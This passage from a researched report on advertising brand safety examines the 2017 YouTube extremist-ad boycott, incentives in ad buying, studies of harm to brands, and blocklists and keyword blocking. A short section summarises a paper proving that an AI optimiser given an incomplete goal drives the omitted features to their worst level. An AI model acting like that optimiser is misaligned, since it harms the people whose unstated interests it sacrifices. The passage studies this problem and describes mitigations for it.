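A likely reason that campaign goals did not rule out extremist placements is that nobody could describe the forbidden content in a form that software could check, at least not as fast as new videos reached YouTube. Crockett described a similar difficulty with fake news, for which the industry had no agreed definition. A failure of foresight is the least convincing explanation, because some advertisers already had lists of approved sites in 2017 and the press had exposed bad placements two years earlier.

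Some contracts had the same gap. Eitan Jankelewitz, a lawyer who advised advertising companies, told the MPs that smaller advertisers might find they had agreed to let their ads run anywhere. If the service did not include checking the sites, a bad placement did not breach the contract. GroupM's contracts with publishers ruled out certain types of site, set a short deadline for removing a misplaced ad and provided for refunds.

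The comparison with the vase is imperfect, though, because the worker sees the vase, whereas nobody at the advertiser or the agency saw the page before the ad ran. A decent person at the agency would not have helped without time to look at the page.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw a lesson from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Cost per sale, like a test score, is easy to measure, but an advertiser that cannot also measure the quality of its placements may do better to reward low cost less.

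### How far an incomplete goal can go wrong

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine how much damage can result when a machine's goal omits things a person cares about. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and prefers more of each, but gives the machine a goal that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. Resources are limited, so once the machine has used them all, it can increase one feature only by reducing another. Each feature also has a minimum level. The machine keeps working until its score on the features in the goal is as high as those limits allow.

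"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the goal ends up at its minimum. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the goal does mention. That would raise its score, so the machine could not have settled yet.

The second theorem covers cases in which the loss has no limit. Loosely, this happens when pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and when at least one omitted feature can fall very low. The machine may then help at first, but it will eventually push the person's welfare below any level chosen in advance, whichever features the person left out.

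The first theorem, taken literally, predicts that a campaign aimed only at sales will place all its ads on the worst pages available. Google itself estimated that one ad in 100,000 ran on the videos in the press reports. Even if the true rate was many times higher, the prediction is far off.

The main reason is that the ad market does not meet the model's assumption about resources. In the model, the machine can always increase sales by giving up some decency. In an ad auction, choosing a worse page increases sales only if that page costs less for the same response, and often it doesn't. There are also few extremist videos to advertise on, rival bidders raise the price of any underpriced placement, and a campaign stops when its budget runs out.

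The theorem applies better to made-for-advertising sites. These were cheaper, and anyone who understood how the buyers' software selected sites could build more of them. The advertisers in the ANA's study had not set out to fund such sites, but a fifth of their impressions ran on them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two ways of making an incomplete goal safe to use. One is to hold the omitted features constant while the machine improves the rest. An advertiser does something like this when it restricts a campaign to approved sites and lets the software optimise among them.

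The other option is to revise the goal at regular intervals, each time including the features that matter most at that point. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to react, and if the person sees the current state of the world before each revision. Advertisers did revise their instructions, but most had to learn from The Times where their ads were running.

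### Who had a reason to look

Another explanation is that the goals were adequate but the supervision was poor. On this view, any buyer, human or software, will buy badly if nobody checks the work, and the people who could have checked had reasons not to.

Agencies had the most direct incentive to buy cheap ad space. Smith told the MPs that an agency could widen its margin by reaching the agreed audience as cheaply as possible. Some agencies also bought ad space themselves and resold it to their own clients. An agency that does this acts as a principal, and the ANA warns in its study that a principal need not serve the client's interests unless the contract requires it.

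The investigations firm Kroll interviewed 35 people for that study, mostly from companies in the middle of the chain. The interviewees said that agencies' performance pay often depended on how much money they saved the client, and that the advertiser's own negotiators were also told to cut costs. Some advertisers had decided not to bring the buying in-house because they "don't want the liability". If they had known where their ads ran, they would have been obliged to act.

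Google also had little reason to look for extremist placements while it considered the problem "tiny". Once the boycott gave it a reason, it quickly marked far more videos unsafe. Advertisers' campaign goals had not changed, which is strong evidence for the supervision view.

Made-for-advertising sites declined after ANA publicised them. Their average share of spending fell from 15% to 6.2% by the following year's study, according to MediaPost's *ANA Finds DSP Reach Improving*, while the number of sites and apps per advertiser fell from 44,000 to 22,634. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* reports a share of 0.5% for the third quarter of 2025. The drop is too large to dismiss, even though the participating advertisers differed from one study to the next and companies that volunteer for such studies are probably more attentive than most.

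Advertisers using much the same tools also get very different results. In the first quarter of 2026, the better performers in ANA's benchmark turned 54% of their spending into impressions that met its quality standard, compared with 32.1% for the weaker group. The standard excludes fraud, made-for-advertising sites and ads that nobody could see, but it does not cover extremist content.

The supervision view explains the Jaguar Land Rover case less well, because the company took precautions and its ad still appeared on an Islamic State video. This is probably because blocklists work better against made-for-advertising sites than against extremist videos. The ANA put the number of made-for-advertising sites at about 4,500, and blocking one blocks all its pages. An extremist can upload a new video to YouTube within minutes, and no list of sites will catch it. Better incentives would have led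 more people to check placements, but someone would still have had to judge each video, because the campaign goal gave the software no way to do it.

### What buyers could see afterwards

Four years after the boycott, many advertisers still did not know where their ads were running. Over three months, reporters and automated browsers found ads for well-known brands on almost 60 websites that carried false claims about Covid-19, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Financing fake news* (2021). Ads for Amazon services appeared on more than 30 of them. Of the organisations the Bureau contacted, only the US Department of Veterans Affairs said it knew which sites carried its ads. The department said it blocked misinformation sites, but new ones appeared too quickly for it to guarantee that its ads would avoid them all.

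The fashion company Ted Baker replied that where its ads appeared was "specific to each individual user", which is true but doesn't answer the question. The finding depends on what press offices chose to say and may make advertisers seem to know less than they did. The clothing retailer Asos said it regularly reviewed the sites that carried its ads, so it must have had at least a partial list. Elkington told the Bureau that some brands were "buying blind" because they wanted huge audiences at low cost.

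The log file is the fullest record, with an entry for every impression. Of the 67 advertisers that volunteered for the ANA's 2023 study, 46 dropped out because they could not overcome the legal and other obstacles to obtaining their logs. Kroll heard about many buyers who did not know what log files were. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported that 21 of 39 participants in a later ANA study had full access to their logs.

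Most advertisers rely on the placement reports in their buying tools. Google's reports were more detailed in 2026 than in 2017, but they still had gaps.

| Google report | What the buyer can look up | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Where ads showed", in Google Ads | YouTube channels and videos, websites and apps | Placements below a minimum number of impressions or interactions |
| Performance Max placements | Websites, apps and YouTube videos, with impressions for each | Clicks, sales and cost for each placement, and the names of sites whose owners conceal them |
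| YouTube report in Display & Video 360 | YouTube placements | Placements below a minimum number of impressions or interactions |

Google's *About the “Where ads showed” report* warns buyers that the list may omit placements where an ad appeared only a couple of times. Its *Report on YouTube & partners line items* gives the same warning for Google's demand-side platform. Leaving out these placements is reasonable when the aim is to judge performance, but it works badly for brand safety. At the rate Google estimated in 2017, a campaign of 25 million impressions would include about 250 bad ones. If those were spread over 200 videos, most of the videos would have only one or two each, and the report could omit nearly all of them.

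If YouTube deletes a video after the ad has run, the entry in the Google Ads report becomes "Unknown Channel", and the advertiser may never learn what its ad appeared beside. This is more likely to happen with the worst videos, because YouTube is more likely to remove them.

Performance Max gives Google's software the most freedom, spreading one campaign across search, YouTube, Gmail and other websites to meet the advertiser's goal. Google's *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns* describes its placement report as a brand safety tool and tells advertisers not to use it to judge performance. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Now Shows PMax Placement Report Details* (2026), the version under "When and where ads showed" was empty for at least some advertisers until the week of 18 February 2026. Search Engine Journal found that others still had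 an empty report after that.

Google's reports break down a Performance Max campaign's clicks, sales and costs by channel, such as YouTube or Gmail, but not by individual site or video. An advertiser that finds a dubious site in the reports can see how many times its ad appeared there, but not how much it spent there or how many sales it would lose by excluding the site.

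## Whether a bad placement harms the advertiser

Researchers have tried to measure how much a bad placement harms an advertiser by showing people an ad beside offensive content, telling them about such a placement, or telling them whom the company's advertising had funded. The results conflict most in studies where people only see the ad.

### People who see the ad

The experiment closest to the YouTube case found no harm. In *Brand safety*, Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018) showed 200 adults eight short videos each in laboratories in Chicago and Austin. An unskippable seven-second ad ran before each video. Two videos were neutral, two violent, two sexual and two about Islamic State. One of the Islamic State videos came from CNN or Al Jazeera, and the other was amateur footage that YouTube had removed. Neither showed graphic violence, because the researchers wanted to separate the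 effect of extremism from that of gore.

After the last video, participants rated the ads and brands. On a scale from 1 to 6, brands advertised before the Islamic State videos scored 4.53 on average, and those advertised before the neutral videos scored 4.44. Purchase intention was 37.9% and 37.7%, respectively. Neither these differences nor those in memory and liking were statistically significant, and sensors on the participants' fingers detected no extra arousal during the ads.

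The research team's sponsors include Google, Facebook and several television networks, and the researchers argue that this mix keeps them independent. A bigger concern is how little the participants remembered. Asked to pick out the advertised brands from a list, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who barely remember an ad are unlikely to think less of the brand because of the video that followed. But viewers at home forget most ads too, so the participants' poor memory may make the result more realistic.

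The order of the ad and the content may also matter. Bellman and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Bushman, who put ads in the breaks of violent and sexual television programmes. Viewers remembered those ads less well and chose fewer discount coupons for the advertised brands. The usual explanation is distraction, since a viewer still thinking about a fight pays less attention to the ad that follows. This distraction does not arise when the ad runs before the video. Bellman's team did not test ads in the middle of videos, so they may also have missed that effect.

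Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami (2023) found that even mildly negative content can harm an advertiser. They showed 311 consumers a 15-second McDonald's ad in the middle of a news story about children. In the positive story the children had a friendly encounter with a police officer, and in the negative one a dentist gave them poor service. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary, *Is Your Brand Protected?* (2023), the negative story reduced people's loyalty to the brand, their opinion of its value and the price they would pay. If that applied generally, almost any unhappy news story would be a bad place to advertise. But McDonald's serves many children, so a story about poor service to children may have been more relevant to the brand than the researchers intended.

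*Spillover Effects of Brand Safety Violations in Social Media* (Lee, Kim and Lim, 2021) reports two experiments with ads beside offensive posts. Participants became more inclined to speak badly of the brand, partly because they blamed it for approving or overlooking the placement. This happened only when they found the ad intrusive.

In the largest set of experiments, reported in *Brands in Unsafe Places* (2025), Grewal, Vana and Stephen showed online participants a screenshot of an ad and asked them to rate the brand from 1 to 7.

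| Ad | Unsafe content | Comparison | Participants | Rating with unsafe content | Rating in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional clothing company | Facebook post about vaping and health | Ad with nothing beside it | 296 | 3.78 | 4.25 |
| AT&T | Twitter post about antisemitic behaviour | Post about Hanukkah | 299 | 3.90 | 4.80 |
| Fictional clothing company | YouTube video about vaping at children's concerts | Video about a coffee shop | 397 | 3.42 | 4.15 |
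| Nissan and Disney | YouTube video of David Duke | Ad alone | 351 | 3.70 | 4.58 |
| Nissan and Disney | The same Duke video | Sombre video about racism in medicine | 327 | 3.80 | 4.47 |

The Nissan ad actually ran on the Duke video in 2018. The ratings fell by between about 0.5 and 0.9 points. Bellman's experiment was precise enough to detect a drop of that size, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

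How the researchers asked about the brands is a better explanation for the difference. In the newer experiments, each person saw one ad with one piece of content and rated the brand immediately. Someone asked whether Nissan is trustworthy right after seeing its ad on a former Klan leader's video can guess what the researchers are interested in. On a phone, the same person might scroll past without connecting the two. Bellman's participants also had to watch what they were shown, so forced exposure can't account for the whole difference. But they saw eight ads before anyone asked about a brand, and every ad came before the content.

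The two research teams that found harm from offensive content also disagree about how the harm happens. Lee's participants blamed the brand, whereas Grewal's trusted it less without holding it any more responsible for the placement.

### Serious news

The last experiment in the table suggests that grim news doesn't carry the same risk as hateful content, though advertisers often treat the two alike. The video about racism in medicine, which covered deaths of mothers in childbirth, put viewers in a worse mood, but they rated Nissan at 4.47, almost the same as the 4.49 from people who saw the ad alone.

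Much larger surveys by Stagwell, a group that owns advertising agencies, support the same conclusion. In spring 2024 its research company, HarrisX, interviewed 49,990 American adults online and tested ten real ads from ten brands beside various kinds of news. Stagwell (2024) reported that ads beside stories on politics, inflation and crime did as well as those beside business, entertainment and sport. Among Generation Z, average purchase intent was 65% beside articles on the Middle East conflict, 66% beside inflation and 67% beside crime, according to MediaPost's *Stagwell Study Finds Current Brand Safety Standards Are Unnecessarily Broad*. Among women with children, it was 70% beside both inflation and business.

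HarrisX repeated the study with 22,116 British adults and with 9,876 people in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan and Vietnam, and reported the same result each time. Stagwell, which owns HarrisX, paid for the research as part of a campaign to persuade companies to advertise in news.

The purchase intent figures are also implausibly high as forecasts, since far fewer than 70% of people who see an ad buy the product. But the same exaggeration affects every topic, so it mostly cancels out in a comparison. More seriously, people may answer such questions from their general opinion of a brand, in which case the survey would miss a small effect of the article. HarrisX also tested only established news, so its results don't show whether advertising on a Combat 18 video is safe for a brand.

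Stagwell's results are hard to reconcile with the dentist experiment. The difference may be that the McDonald's ad interrupted a story people were watching, while a reader can ignore an ad beside an article. But the dentist experiment tested only one brand and one pair of stories, and the evidence that ordinary bad news is harmless covers many more of both.

### People who hear about it

Bellman and colleagues suggested that the real danger was a scandal in the press, which would reach far more people than the few who saw the ad. Grewal and colleagues tested this by giving some participants a written description of the Nissan incident without the screenshot. Reading about the placement was about as damaging as seeing it. Those who read the description rated Nissan at 3.73, compared with 3.70 among those who saw the ad on the video.

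The effect looks much smaller outside an experiment. Grewal and colleagues also collected 6.7 million tweets about 86 brands from the week before and the week after a reported brand safety incident. Software scored the tone of each tweet from –1 to +1. After an incident, the average fell by 0.003 to 0.011, depending on how many days they counted. The largest drop is about half of one percent of the scale. Expressions of trust also fell, but over the full week the drop was indistinguishable from zero.

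Journalists had covered these incidents, so they should be among the worst cases. But most tweets that mention a large company have nothing to do with its advertising, so they would dilute even a strong reaction among people who had heard the news. The fall was larger for less familiar or less liked brands, and larger for hate speech than for sexual content.

A company can limit the damage by responding quickly. In another of Grewal's experiments, with 559 participants, a brand scored 4.04 if it said nothing after an incident, 4.33 if it responded weeks later, and 4.77 if it responded immediately.

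### People who learn where the money went

People can express opinions and intentions without acting on them. Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, gave 4,039 Americans a reason to answer truthfully by offering them a $25 gift card from one of six companies. After participants chose, the researchers told some of them that the company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation websites, and then let them choose again.

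In the control group, 4% of participants switched to another company. The share was 13 percentage points higher among those who had learned about the ads. Explaining that automated platforms played a large part in placing the ads reduced this increase only to 10 points. The increase was 8 points when participants saw a ranking that showed all six companies advertising on such sites to different degrees. Those who switched gave up about 39% of what the card was worth to them, or $9.85.

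This experiment is the best evidence that a bad placement can reduce a company's sales, though about five in six people kept their first choice. Frequent customers, whose business matters most, reacted less. The experiment measured only one decision, made just after people heard the bad news. In ordinary life, they may hear it weeks before they next go shopping, or never.

Some of the publicity left out the last point. *Stanford researchers find that 67% of advertisers unknowingly place ads on misinformation* (2024), published by NewsGuard, whose ratings of news sites the researchers used, described a 13% fall in demand for brands "when their ads appear on these websites". But the ads had already appeared before the experiment began, and people changed their choices because they heard about them. If only one customer in 100 ever learned of the placement, the company would lose about 0.13%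 of its customers from a 13-point effect.

Other organisations that benefit from concern about brand safety have reported larger effects. CHEQ, which sells protection against bad placements, ran an experiment in 2018 with parts of the advertising group IPG. More than 2,000 people chose a website to visit and saw video ads for BMW or Hulu alongside safe or unsafe content. Marketing Dive reported a "2.8 times decrease" in people's intent to associate with the brands, which is hard to interpret because nothing can fall by more than 100%. AList Daily reported that willingness to associate with a brand fell by 21% when the content was something the brand or its industry would want to avoid. It also reported that purchase intent halved. The random assignment was sound, but the experiment again measured only what people said they would do.

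The Trustworthy Accountability Group, which certifies advertising companies, and the Brand Safety Institute surveyed 1,017 consumers about hypothetical cases. According to MarTech Series' *Survey Finds Brand Safety Crisis Can Prompt Consumer Backlash Against Brand*, more than 80% said they would buy less of a product they regularly used, or stop buying it, if its ads appeared alongside extreme or dangerous content. Only about 17% of Ahmad's participants switched when they had to give something up to do so. The two studies involved different content, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap, but Ahmad and colleagues also found signs of a large difference between what people said and what they chose.

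### What advertisers believed and would pay

Ahmad and colleagues also surveyed 442 people, mostly executives and managers, recruited through executive education programmes at two universities. Only 20% thought their company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites. Among companies whose staff asked for a check and for which the researchers had data, about 81% had ads there. Many of these executives probably did not know how much automated buying raises the risk. Among the 100 most active advertisers, about 80% of those using digital advertising platforms in a given week appeared on misinformation sites, compared with about 8% of those that did not.

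41% of the respondents believed that consumers react against such companies, yet 74% asked for the check. To request it, they only had to give a company name and an email address. When the researchers offered a 15-minute session on how to avoid these sites, 18% signed up.

Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami surveyed 223 advertising professionals at companies that spent at least $10 million a year on ads. More than 80% called brand safety a major concern, and respondents said they would pay a premium of nearly 50% for guaranteed safe placements. Marketing Dive reported that 57.78% of senior executives and 46.84% of managers and directors were willing to pay extra. Those percentages are more likely to be the sizes of the premium, because Smith and colleagues, like ARF, describe the overall figure that way.

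A 50% premium on ad space priced at $2 per thousand impressions adds $1 per thousand. If one impression in 100,000 is bad, as Google estimated for YouTube in 2017, the buyer would pay $100 to avoid each bad impression. No experiment supports a harm of that size. The respondents may have thought bad placements were far more common, or counted much more content as bad. They were also answering a hypothetical question about their employer's money.

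Chief executives gave a different impression in a survey by Stagwell. Of more than 1,000 CEOs and board directors in 14 countries, 69% agreed that companies apply brand safety rules so heavily that they hurt both advertisers and the media (Fortune, 2025). The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since a person can hold that view and still worry about terrorism videos.

### Sales, reputation or principle

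The right constraint for a buying system depends on what the advertiser is trying to protect. If the advertiser is protecting sales, the system should count the expected harm as a cost when it sets its bid. Suppose an impression is worth a fifth of a cent to an insurer, one viewer in 20 is already a customer, and each lost customer costs the insurer $40. If one in every 1,000 of those customers left after seeing the ad beside an extremist video, the expected loss would be a fifth of a cent per impression, which would cancel the ad's value.

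An experiment with 200 people can't detect a change of one in 1,000, so Bellman's result doesn't rule out enough harm to make these placements not worth buying, even at a low price. But the total loss is small when they are rare. In this example, a $50,000 campaign with 250 bad impressions would lose 50 cents. An advertiser concerned only with sales should therefore refuse such placements when it can identify them cheaply and spend very little on finding the rest.

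An advertiser that wants to protect its reputation may gain little from cutting 250 bad impressions to 25, since a single screenshot can damage it. Lowering bids slightly for risky content is a poor defence, because the software will still buy the placement when the price is low enough. The advertiser needs to block the content most likely to make news and have someone ready to respond on the day a placement becomes public. Each story does more harm to a little-known or unpopular brand, though journalists are probably more interested in famous ones.

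An advertiser acting on principle doesn't need any of these experiments. If it is wrong to pay a neo-Nazi group, it is wrong even when no customer finds out and the ad increases sales. The advertiser would have to exclude every seller that passes money to such a group, which it can't do using only ratings of page content.

Concern for reputation best fits how most companies behaved in 2017. Many left YouTube after journalists contacted them or named other brands, and some returned within weeks, before anyone outside Google could show that the problem was solved. Principle probably mattered more to a charity such as Marie Curie, whose donors had not given money to fund Combat 18. Principle may also explain why so many of the executives in Ahmad's study wanted to know where their ads ran, even though most did not expect customers to care.

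All of these motives can justify refusing to advertise on terrorist and neo-Nazi videos, but a rule against "negative" content would also exclude reports about war or crime. The same motives give an advertiser much less reason to avoid those reports, because most of the evidence shows no loss of sales or goodwill from appearing beside them, and the money goes to a news organisation.

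## Exclusion lists, approved lists and blocked words

The simplest way to control where bidding software places an ad is to give it a list. An exclusion list, or blocklist, contains the sites, channels or words that a campaign must avoid. An inclusion list restricts a campaign's ads to approved sites or channels.

### Who keeps the lists

An exclusion list often grows out of complaints. When someone notices an ad on a bad site, the advertiser or its agency adds the site's domain name to a file and uploads the file to its buying tool, the demand-side platform (DSP). The DSP compares the domain in each bid request with the file and doesn't bid if it finds a match. Buyers can also list seller accounts, which blocks every site that sells through them. Antitrust orders now limit the lists that the largest US agencies may use, and MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG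 Merger Condition* (2026) covers an appeal against one of those limits.

An exclusion list starts to go out of date as soon as new sites appear. Google's account-level exclusions of 2017 let an advertiser apply one list to all its campaigns, but someone still had to keep adding to it. Google acknowledged in *Giving advertisers more control over where their ads run* (2021) that this was hard for small advertisers with few staff, and it introduced dynamic exclusion lists, which a brand safety organisation or industry group can write. The advertiser uploads the list to Google Ads and schedules automatic updates, so new entries take effect without anyone at the advertiser reading them. This saves a lot of work, but the list's author now decides which sites to exclude, and any mistake affects every advertiser that uses the list.

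An inclusion list takes more work at the start because someone has to approve each site before the campaign can use it. On Google's display network, advertisers can create one by selecting specific sites and apps as "managed placements", as the agency Seer Interactive explains.

| List | What it names | Who usually writes it | Where it applies | A site or page nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
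| Exclusion list | Sites, channels or seller accounts | The advertiser, its agency or an outside organisation | In the buying tool, before the bid | Can carry the ad |
| Inclusion list | Sites or channels | The advertiser or its agency | In the buying tool, before the bid | Can't carry the ad |
| Keyword list | Words in a page's text or address | The advertiser or its agency, often from a standard list | Before the bid, or on the page after the auction | Can carry the ad unless it contains a listed word |

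The last column matters most when new sites appear quickly. Suppose 2,000 sites join an ad network every day, and two of them are run by extremists. If somebody takes a month to find and list each bad site, an advertiser with an exclusion list could have its ads appear on about 60 such sites at any time. An advertiser with an inclusion list would avoid them all, but it would also miss the other 1,998 sites that join each day until somebody reviews them.

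Google took action against 1.6 million publisher sites in 2020, or about 4,400 a day, which gives an idea of the scale of the problem, though the figure includes only the sites it caught. The owner of a blocked site can also move it to a new domain for a few dollars. Exclusion lists that name only the old domain then no longer block the site, but inclusion lists still do, because nobody has approved the new domain.

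An inclusion list limits how many people a campaign reaches, and small publishers lose income, since a good local news site that no agency has heard of earns nothing from such a campaign. Advertisers mostly accepted the risks of exclusion lists until 2017, when one of the largest advertisers tried an inclusion list instead.

### JPMorgan Chase cuts its list to 5,000 sites

In late February 2017, New York Times reporter Sapna Maheshwari was investigating the finances of a network of fake news sites. On one of them, among lewd clickbait pictures, she found an ad for JPMorgan Chase's private client services. According to Talking Biz News, she sent a screenshot to Kristin Lemkau, the bank's chief marketing officer, who said the bank would have people audit the 400,000 sites where it advertised.

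The bank first checked 30 days of records for the 400,000 sites and found that only 12,000, or 3%, had led to any activity beyond an impression, according to WARC's summary of the Times article. A member of staff then opened each of the 12,000 and rejected 7,000 that did not meet the bank's requirements, leaving 5,000 for the inclusion list. At a minute per site, one person would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to check 12,000 sites and more than three years to check 400,000.

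The bank had dropped almost 99% of its sites. Lemkau told the Times that the cost of impressions and the visibility of the ads had changed little, and that "we haven't seen any deterioration on our performance metrics".

The case shows that a very large advertiser could switch to a manually checked list of sites within weeks without an immediate rise in its costs. Ken Van Every of DataXu, a company that made buying software, pointed out that the most popular sites have far more traffic than the rest, and most of them were probably on the bank's list already. An advertiser may therefore still reach most of the people it wants to after dropping hundreds of thousands of tiny sites.

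The bank's result does not prove that the other 395,000 sites were worthless. When Lemkau spoke, the new list had been running for "only a few days", too short a time to tell whether the bank was winning fewer customers. The bank also chose its sites using only one month's records. If all 400,000 sites had been equally good, each with a 3% chance of producing a click in a given month, about 12,000 would still have produced one and about 388,000 would have looked useless. The next month, a mostly different 12,000 would have produced clicks. Some sites were surely better than others, but one month's records can't distinguish them from sites that got clicks by chance.

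The bank gave no count of bad placements before or after the change, so the gain in safety is also unknown. Some of the 7,000 rejected sites may just have been a poor fit for a bank, rather than extremist or false. Still, all of them looked fine in the performance data because they had produced some activity, and more than half of the sites with activity failed when a person checked them.

One bank's experience also can't show what would happen if every advertiser did the same. If hundreds of large advertisers bid only on the same few thousand sites, prices there would rise. The companies that handle ads between advertisers and sites would also lose business. Eric Franchi, co-founder of the ad-tech company Undertone, told the Times that prospects were "pretty dim" for a platform paid a percentage of the ads it handles if its volume fell by 95%.

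The list grew from 5,000 to about 10,000 sites within six months, according to Digiday's *JPMorgan Chase has doubled the number of sites it advertises on*. Van Every guessed that publishers had read about the list and asked to be on it. Most of the growth came early. MediaRadar found 50% more sites with Chase ads in May than in April, but only 6% more in August than in July.

The bank took a similar approach to YouTube. It stayed off the platform for six months and returned with its own tool, which scores how well channels suit the brand. A Chase employee then audits each channel before approving it, as Digiday's *‘It’s certainly never going to end’* describes. The bank's executives said they had been moving towards inclusion lists before the scandal, and that the risk of its ads appearing on extremist videos had been "fairly low".

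As in the website audit, software shortens the list enough for people to review it. But the employee approves a channel, which can later upload a video that the bank would have refused. Pete Rooney, the head of the bank's programmatic team, said he knew of no "silver bullet" for screening individual videos automatically.

### How sites get around the lists

Both kinds of list work by comparing names, so they fail when a seller gives a false name. In domain spoofing, a seller tells bidders that an impression is on a reputable site when it is somewhere else. The reputable site's name won't be on an exclusion list and may well be on an approved list.

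AdExchanger's *Business Insider Spots The Spoofers; Ad Execs Anxious Over Chrome Ad Blocker* (2017) describes a 2016 case in which an advertiser planned to cancel its private deal with Business Insider because it could spend $40,000 a day on the site's ad space more cheaply through the open exchange. Business Insider checked and could find only $97 of open-market spending by that advertiser.

In 2017 the industry introduced a defence called ads.txt, a public file in which each site lists the exchanges and seller accounts that may sell its ad space. If a bid request lists Business Insider as the site but uses an account missing from Business Insider's file, the DSP can reject it. A companion standard, sellers.json, requires each exchange to publish a list of its accounts and their owners, although exchanges can mark an owner as confidential.

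Dark pooling, in which unrelated sites share one seller account, gets around these checks because a low-quality site can put the shared account's number in its own ads.txt file. An exclusion list can still catch the site if it includes the site's real domain and the request gives that domain. But Vekaria and colleagues also describe pools run by middlemen, in which a request may name an acceptable site in the pool although the ad will appear on a bad one, and a list of domains cannot catch this substitution.

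To find out how common pooling was, the researchers took 669 misinformation sites from other scholars' lists and checked each one against fact-checkers' ratings. In February 2022 they collected the ads.txt files of these sites and about 20,000 popular ones. They found 79,000 accounts listed in more than one site's file, and 8,700 of those pools included a misinformation site. These 8,700 pools averaged 412 sites, compared with 20 for the others, and 85% of them mixed sites with different owners, compared with 41% of the others.

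A site can write anything in its own file, so these figures only suggest that pooling took place. To check, the team loaded every misinformation site twice in an automated browser and looked for other companies' account numbers in the ad traffic. This confirmed that the 297 pools were in use. Google had issued the account numbers for 120 of them. A Google programme lets approved partners manage many publishers' ad space through one account, and 27 misinformation sites were selling through such partners.

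The researchers then visited each site ten more times and clicked on the ads to identify the advertisers. They recorded 4,246 ads from 2,068 brands. They classed 55 of these brands as reputable because their websites ranked among the 1,000 most popular, although that measures fame more than reputation. More than half of the misinformation sites in a dark pool carried an ad from at least one of the 55 brands, compared with less than a third of the sites outside any pool. The paper gives the gap as "nearly 20%", meaning percentage points, but the pooled sites were more than one and a half times as likely to have such an ad.

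Pooling may not explain all of this correlation. A busy site with many ad slots has more reason to join pools and more room for ads of every kind. Some of the brands may never have tried to avoid these sites.

The brands' replies, though only 11, are better evidence that pooling makes lists ineffective. Eight brands confirmed that they had neither known about the ads nor intended them, and four of the companies were using a brand safety service. One wrote that the misinformation site was missing from the logs its DSP had supplied, and that its verification vendor, Integral Ad Science (IAS), had not flagged the site. If those logs were complete, the bidder had received another site's name, so adding the misinformation site to an exclusion list would not have helped.

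Campaigners persuaded 820 brands to add Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, to their exclusion lists, but this had a limited effect. Breitbart still carried ads from more brands than any other site in Vekaria's study, although only two of those brands were on the list of 55. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023), a later study of fraud in online advertising, reports that Breitbart used pooled accounts to get around blocklists.

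An advertiser could block the whole account, but in a pool of 412 sites that would also block many others. Some of them would be innocent, because ad companies have told publishers to list account numbers the publishers don't control in their files, and have then pooled those publishers' ad space with that of unrelated sites. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) puts part of the blame on ad networks, which check sellers poorly and earn more when they sell more, and an advertiser cannot fix that by improving its own list.

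### Blocked words

A list of sites allows or excludes a whole newspaper, so advertisers block words to separate its football report from its report of a massacre. A verification vendor's software searches the page's text or address for the listed words and withholds the ad if it finds one, either before the bid or after the auction, when the ad is about to load. Some publishers run the lists themselves. The Financial Times lets buyers supply their own keywords, according to CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019).

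Keyword-blocking software matches text without checking its meaning in context. CHEQ's examples include a story about the first image of a black hole, blocked for the word "violent", and one about wildlife at Chernobyl, blocked for "disaster". Hearst, a magazine publisher, had trouble with articles about the Duchess of Sussex because her title contains "sex".

Words also stay on the lists long after the events that led advertisers to add them. Advertisers blocked "Manchester" after the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, and some were still blocking it in 2019. Others blocked "Paris" when Notre Dame burned in 2019, which later kept their ads off Reuters' coverage of the 2024 Paris Olympics. A media buyer who adds a word during a crisis avoids an embarrassing screenshot of a client's ad beside the news, but nobody at the agency has a similar reason to remove the word later, because the publisher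 loses the money.

The pandemic was the largest case. In Allan (2026), *Advertiser blocklists spread during pandemic and have only got worse*, the head of Newsworks, which promotes British newspapers to advertisers, recalls that "coronavirus" and "Covid-19" spread across hundreds and perhaps thousands of lists in 2020. Readership was booming, but the lists kept ads off government announcements, practical advice and even weather forecasts. Newsworks, an interested party, forecast that British publishers would lose up to £50 million. The government wrote to the 100 largest advertisers asking them to support journalism.

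A list of blocked words cannot separate accurate reporting on a virus from false stories about it, because both use the virus's name. In January and February 2020, a start-up called AdVerif.AI visited 1,000 questionable websites ten times a day and found ads beside false stories about Covid-19. Google had placed 69% of those ads, AdExchanger reported. The study ended too early to show how the sites fared once advertisers started blocking the virus's name, but the same list would have blocked ads on both their stories and newspapers' coverage.

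Gay publishers have a worse problem, because the blocked words describe their readers. CHEQ found that 73% of the safe articles on LGBT sites contained a blocked word such as "lesbian" or "same-sex". Smith and colleagues cite research which found that a tool that rated social media influencers as "family friendly" was also biased against LGBTQ creators, because its list included "queer" and "gay".

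Blocking the word "slavery" has similarly hurt coverage of Black history. It kept ads off an investigation into 400 years of American slavery and a story about the birth of the Duchess of Sussex's son. According to Media Update, Gabriel Dorosz, who wrote a brand safety report for the news publishers' association INMA, counts Black-owned publishers among those that keyword blocking has hurt.

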